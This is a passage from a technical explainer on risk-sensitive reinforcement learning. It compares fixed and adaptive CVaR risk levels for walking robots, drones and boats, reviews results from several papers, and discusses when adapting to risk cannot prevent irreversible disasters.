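| Flat | baseline | 100% | 1.35 |
| Ramp | 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 |
| Ramp | 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 |
| Ramp | baseline | 30% | 1.18 |
| Grass | 0.05 | 85% | 1.01 |
| Grass | 0.25 | 60% | 1.14 |
| Grass | baseline | 55% | 1.09 |

The success rate was highest at a level of 0.25 on the ramp and 0.05 on grass. The baseline tended to fail by losing its balance, while the policy at 0.05 failed to climb the ramp in 30% of trials. Stopping halfway up the ramp is also a failure, but it may be much less serious than a fall.

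The percentages in the table don't fit the stated 15 trials per policy and terrain. Only 60% and 100% are possible with 15 trials, whereas all of them are possible with 20.

Even with 20 trials, the evidence is stronger for some differences than for others. If 0.25 and the baseline were equally good on the ramp, a gap as large as the observed one would occur about 3% of the time. On grass, the equivalent figure is about 8% for 0.05 and the baseline, and about 16% for 0.05 and 0.25. The gap between 0.05 and 0.25 on the ramp could easily be chance. The experiment therefore suggests, but doesn't firmly establish, that the best level changes with the terrain.

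### Choosing a policy from observed returns

The robot doesn't know which terrain it is on, so Zeng and Dixit use a bandit algorithm to choose its policy. Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly among options whose average rewards are unknown, and here each option is a policy.

1. Run every policy for one short episode and record its return.
2. Give each policy a score that combines its average return so far with a bonus for uncertainty.
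3. Run the policy with the highest score for another episode.
4. Update that policy's average and repeat from step 2.

The score is

mean + √(2v ln(3/δ) / N) + 3B ln(3/δ) / N

Here N is the number of episodes the policy has run, v is the variance of its returns, B is the range of possible returns, and δ is a small error probability that shrinks as the episodes accumulate. The bonus makes rarely used policies more likely to be tried again, and it shrinks as N grows.

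Zeng and Dixit ran the bandit seven times on each terrain. Within 5,000 time steps, or about two minutes, it settled on the baseline on flat ground and on the 0.25 policy on the ramp. On grass, it dropped the 0.05 policy and chose the 0.25 policy 53% of the time and the baseline 47% of the time.

The method assumes that each policy's average return stays the same, so it may react slowly when the terrain changes. Suppose the baseline has run 500 episodes on flat ground with an average of 1.35, and the 0.25 policy has an average of 1.31. If the robot then reaches a ramp where the baseline averages 1.18, the baseline needs more than 150 further episodes before its overall average falls below 1.31 (ignoring the bonuses). Zeng and Dixit suggest averaging only recent episodes, which adds another setting to tune.

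### How mean return undoes the caution

On grass, the bandit moved away from the policy with the highest success rate. If the success rates in the table carried over, a robot using the bandit's final choices would succeed in about 58% of trials, compared with 85% for the 0.05 policy. It would fail nearly three times as often but earn about 10% more reward per second.

The bandit selected policies by mean return, which is risk-neutral even when some of the policies are cautious. Between the earlier policies A (always 10) and B (12, or −40 in 2% of episodes), it would settle on B, which has the higher mean. The bonus makes this worse at first because it grows with the variance. On grass, the standard deviation of the reward rate was 0.13 for the 0.05 policy and 0.44 for the baseline. If the bandit's own episodes varied in the same proportion, the baseline would have received the larger bonus.

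The length of the episodes matters too. Multiplying each policy's reward rate by its average time upright gives about 78 points per 80-second trial for the 0.05 policy, 67 for 0.25 and 70 for the baseline. This estimate is rough because reward and time may be correlated, but it suggests that a bandit that scored whole trials might have chosen the cautious policy even on mean return. Zeng and Dixit give an episode length of 10, apparently in time steps, which is a fifth of a second at the robot's control rate. With episodes this short, a fall barely lowers the score of the episode in which it happens, and a stumble caused by one policy may lower the score of the next.

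Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that because the bandit uses the training reward and doesn't account for the risk of failure, it doesn't favour safer policies with lower rewards. They leave the use of an explicit risk measure at deployment as an open problem.

### Selecting by a tail score

An obvious remedy is to replace the mean in the bandit's score with CVaR at the target level. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels*, use a bound that shows how much data this could take. With probability at least 1 − γ, a CVaR estimate from n episodes is wrong by at most

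(U/α) √(ln(2/γ) / (2n))

where U is the width of the range of returns. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the error is at most a tenth of that range, each policy needs about 180 episodes at α = 1, 3,000 at 0.25 and 74,000 at 0.05. At 80 seconds per episode, 74,000 episodes would take more than two months of continuous walking. The bound covers the worst case, so many tasks would need less, but two minutes wouldn't be enough.

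Comparing policies by counting falls takes fewer trials when falls are common. A designer needs roughly 50 trials, or about an hour of walking, per policy to have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 15% from one of 40%. The 0.25 policy would fall about 20 times during the comparison, which is acceptable on soft cones but not on a staircase.

The bandit should also subtract the bonus instead of adding it. It would then favour policies that look good even on a pessimistic reading of the data, rather than trying policies that might be good. It might never try a policy without data, so the designer would have to supply initial evidence from simulation.

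### Letting familiarity set the level

Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, change α at every step, according to how unfamiliar the current state is. They measure this with two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second learns to predict the first network's output in the states that the agent visits, so its error is small in familiar states and large in new ones. The level is

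α = e^(−u)

where u is the prediction error divided by its running average. If the error is a tenth of the average, α is 0.90. An average error gives 0.37, and an error three times the average gives 0.05.

They tested the method on a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross obstacles. The adaptive agent eventually failed a quarter as often as a risk-neutral agent and a seventh as often as agents with fixed levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The fixed-level agents therefore fell more often than the risk-neutral one, so lowering α didn't reliably prevent falls in this task. However, the agents at 0.5 and 0.75 earned higher returns than the adaptive agent.

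In another test, the friction and body mass of two simulated robots varied by up to 20% between episodes. With the four-legged robot, the adaptive agent's final return was at least 14% higher than any other agent's, and a fixed level of 0.25 did better than 0.75. With the one-legged robot, a fixed level of 0.75 did better than 0.25, and the adaptive agent only matched the 0.75 level. This is reasonable evidence that one fixed level doesn't suit every robot.

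Their smaller demonstration provides weaker evidence. An agent crosses a grid with lava while wind sometimes turns the agent, and the best level changes with the wind. In a light east wind, failure rates ranged from 34% to 49% across the levels. But each level was tested for only 100 episodes, and with that few, the lowest and highest failure rates among ten equally good levels would differ by about 15 percentage points by chance.

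These results provide little evidence about a finished policy, because Schubert and colleagues measured failures during training. They explain that the level affects only the updates of the policy network, so a deployed policy that no longer learns would not respond to the signal.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. In the guarded maze, an agent that had crossed the guarded zone thousands of times would find it familiar and use a level near 1 there. Caution in states that are unfamiliar but safe can also slow learning, because an agent that avoids them never becomes familiar with them. Schubert and colleagues found that the agents with the strictest levels explored too little in some runs.

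The user now has to choose the formula that turns the error into a level, rather than α itself. Replacing e^(−u) with 1 − u or 1 − u² made the four-legged robot perform considerably worse. None of these formulas includes a term for how much harm is tolerable.

### When the level changes within an episode

Once α depends on the state, it no longer corresponds to a fraction of episodes. The agent may also prepare to act cautiously and then not do so.

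Suppose an agent can give up 1 point at the start to keep the safe policy A available later; otherwise, only B will be available. The surroundings are unfamiliar at first, so α is 0.05 and the agent gives up the point. By the time it has to choose between A and B, the surroundings are familiar and α is 1, so it chooses B.

| Behaviour | Mean | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Level stays at 0.05: pay, then A | 9 | 9 |
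| Level stays at 1: don't pay, then B | 10.96 | −8.8 |
| Level rises from 0.05 to 1: pay, then B | 9.96 | −9.8 |

The changing level produces a result that is worse than simply choosing B, on both measures. No single attitude to risk would justify it.

Time consistency fails here. Rojas and Lee (2025) explain this property in *Ergodic Risk Measures* as a question of whether the agent can change which of two outcomes it ranks as riskier.

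Changing the level within an episode can be correct if the changes follow from one objective for the whole episode. In the game against an adversary from the section on catastrophes, the level changes with the remaining budget. In the two-step example there, it rises from 0.2 to 1 after a loss at the first step.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) keeps such an objective by letting the agent track the reward it has already collected. In a small grid, the agent went to a safe exit at strict levels. At milder levels, it went more often to a risky exit with a higher average return. A user of such a system can change α between episodes without creating the conflict in the table.

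### Later adaptive rules

*DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) chooses a level for each state-action pair during training. It trains several networks and treats their disagreement as a sign that the agent lacks knowledge. It then chooses the level at which the risk score of this disagreement would have changed least from step to step. A stable score may help learning, but it doesn't ensure that the level is cautious enough.

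They tested the method on a simulated drone in 500 flights. Among the densest obstacles, the drone reached the target in 64% of flights, compared with 52% for a risk-neutral agent. It collided in 28%, compared with 25% for the risk-neutral agent, a difference that chance could explain. The success rate was higher because fewer flights ended with neither a collision nor success, 8% compared with 23%.

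*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed levels of α with two earlier rules for adjusting it. One rule lowers α as the nearest obstacle gets closer, and the other adjusts it according to the spread of the predicted returns in the lower tail. The table shows success rates in simulation with a standard distributional agent.

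| Way of setting the level | Boat, hardest course | Indoor drone |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed level | 73.3% (α = 1) | 70.2% (α = 0.5) |
| Distance to obstacle | 74.0% | 63.3% |
| Spread in the tail | 65.3% | 68.7% |

Only one adaptive rule beat the best fixed level, and by just one course out of 150. The best fixed level is known only after testing, so an adaptive rule that came close to it on every task would still be useful, but neither rule came close on both tasks.

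On the easiest boat course, lowering α from 1 to 0.25 reduced success from 93% to 31%, and almost all failures were collisions or exits from the course. The boat's network was trained risk-neutrally, and the lower α affected only how it chose actions. Lowering α as a precaution can therefore make a system more dangerous if it wasn't trained at that level.

Zhang and colleagues criticise rules that turn a sensor reading into a level, because the sensors may miss the hazard. The boat's sensors, for instance, can't detect currents. They instead weight the predicted returns in many ways and score each action by the worst result. Together with a new training method, this raised success on the hardest boat course to 86.7%. Most of the gain came from training, since the new network reached 82.7% with risk-neutral action choices.

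The alternative still has a fixed setting, a radius that limits how unequal the weights may be. Zhang and colleagues chose it on separate validation courses. If returns are roughly normal, the chosen radius lowers an action's score about as much as CVaR does at level 0.95 for the boat and 0.995 for the drone. Their best results therefore came from almost risk-neutral choices.

A safety filter checks each proposed action and corrects it if necessary. *DiffCVaR* (2026) argues that filters with a fixed risk setting become too conservative in dense, fast-moving surroundings, and proposes one that adjusts its risk tolerance during use.

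### Levels imposed from outside

Sometimes an operator or regulator changes the level, and the system has to follow. Wang, Wang and Johansson study how well an algorithm can keep up. They measure the movement of the level over T rounds by its total change,

V_α = Σ |α_t − α_{t−1}|

and define a similar total, V_f, for changes in the costs. If the algorithm can observe gradients and has enough samples, its regret (the total gap to the best achievable CVaR) is at most of the order of

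T^(2/3) (V_α + V_f)^(1/3)

leaving out logarithmic factors. If it sees only costs, the order is T^(4/5) (V_α + V_f)^(1/5).

Reducing the level once from 1 to 0.05 gives a total change of 0.95, whether the reduction is immediate or gradual, so with stable costs the average regret per round shrinks as T grows. Switching between 0.5 and 0.05 every round for 500 rounds gives a total change of about 225. If the switching continues, the total grows in proportion to T, and the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret will shrink.

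The total change in α understates the difficulty of tracking at small levels. The proof depends on changes in 1/α, which rises by 1 when the level falls from 1 to 0.5 and by 10 when it falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The formula above includes this effect in a constant proportional to 1/α², evaluated at the smallest level used. The analysis also assumes convex costs, an assumption that generally fails for neural network policies, so the bounds indicate what makes tracking hard but don't provide a guarantee for a robot.

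The paper's parking example shows a more basic danger, which is that an operator who confuses two conventions for α will adjust it in the wrong direction. The system sets prices to keep a car park at a target occupancy, and α rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the operator is supposed to become more conservative. A larger α is stricter under the paper's first definition of CVaR but milder under the formula used in the analysis, which divides by α. The control should therefore be labelled "more cautious" and "less cautious" as well as with a number.

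Rojas and Lee consider agents that keep learning indefinitely. In their case study, an agent moved between two states, one with a better average reward and the other with a better tail. The level started near 1 and later moved towards 0. Over 50 runs, the agent first learned to stay in the state with the better average, then switched to the other. In a second task, the level stayed fixed while the rewards changed, and the agent again found the state with the better CVaR.

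They argue that a lifelong agent must be able to change how it judges risk, so strict time consistency is undesirable. This seems right when the operator's preferences really change, but it doesn't justify the wasted payment in the earlier example. They also apply CVaR to each time step's reward, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5% of steps, not episodes.

More importantly, their analysis assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption rules out irreversible catastrophes, because the agent can always leave a bad state and try again.

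### When adaptation is unsafe

Suppose policy B causes a fatal disaster once in a thousand episodes. Until the first disaster, every episode of B returns 12, so a bandit will rank B above A whether it scores policies by mean return or by the tail. The first evidence that B is too risky is the disaster itself, so adaptation comes too late to prevent the first death.

Learning from returns is therefore suitable only when the system can recover from its failures and people can accept them, as with a robot that falls on turf. It might also work if near misses give a warning. A robot that often stumbles will probably fall eventually, so the designer can include stumbles in the score. But B has no near misses, and a designer can't assume that any will come before a real catastrophe.

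Where failures are unacceptable, the designer can restrict the bandit to policies that have each passed a separate test of their disaster rate. Selecting by mean return then does less harm, because every available policy is safe enough. The protection is limited, because the test covers only known conditions and adaptation is most useful in unknown ones.

Starting with a strict level and relaxing it later is a natural precaution, but the strict policy can also fail, so it needs testing too. The robot often failed to climb the ramp at α = 0.05, and the boat usually crashed at α = 0.25. A separate emergency action, such as stopping, may be a better fallback for a ground robot, though not for an aircraft.

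Human operators can make the same mistake as the bandit. Each month without a disaster makes a less risk-averse level look reasonable, but 1,000 episodes of B have a 37% chance of passing without one. Before relaxing the level, an operator therefore needs evidence gathered without risking a disaster, for example from a simulator updated with measurements from the new environment. Without such evidence, the level should stay where it is, even if the system looks too cautious.
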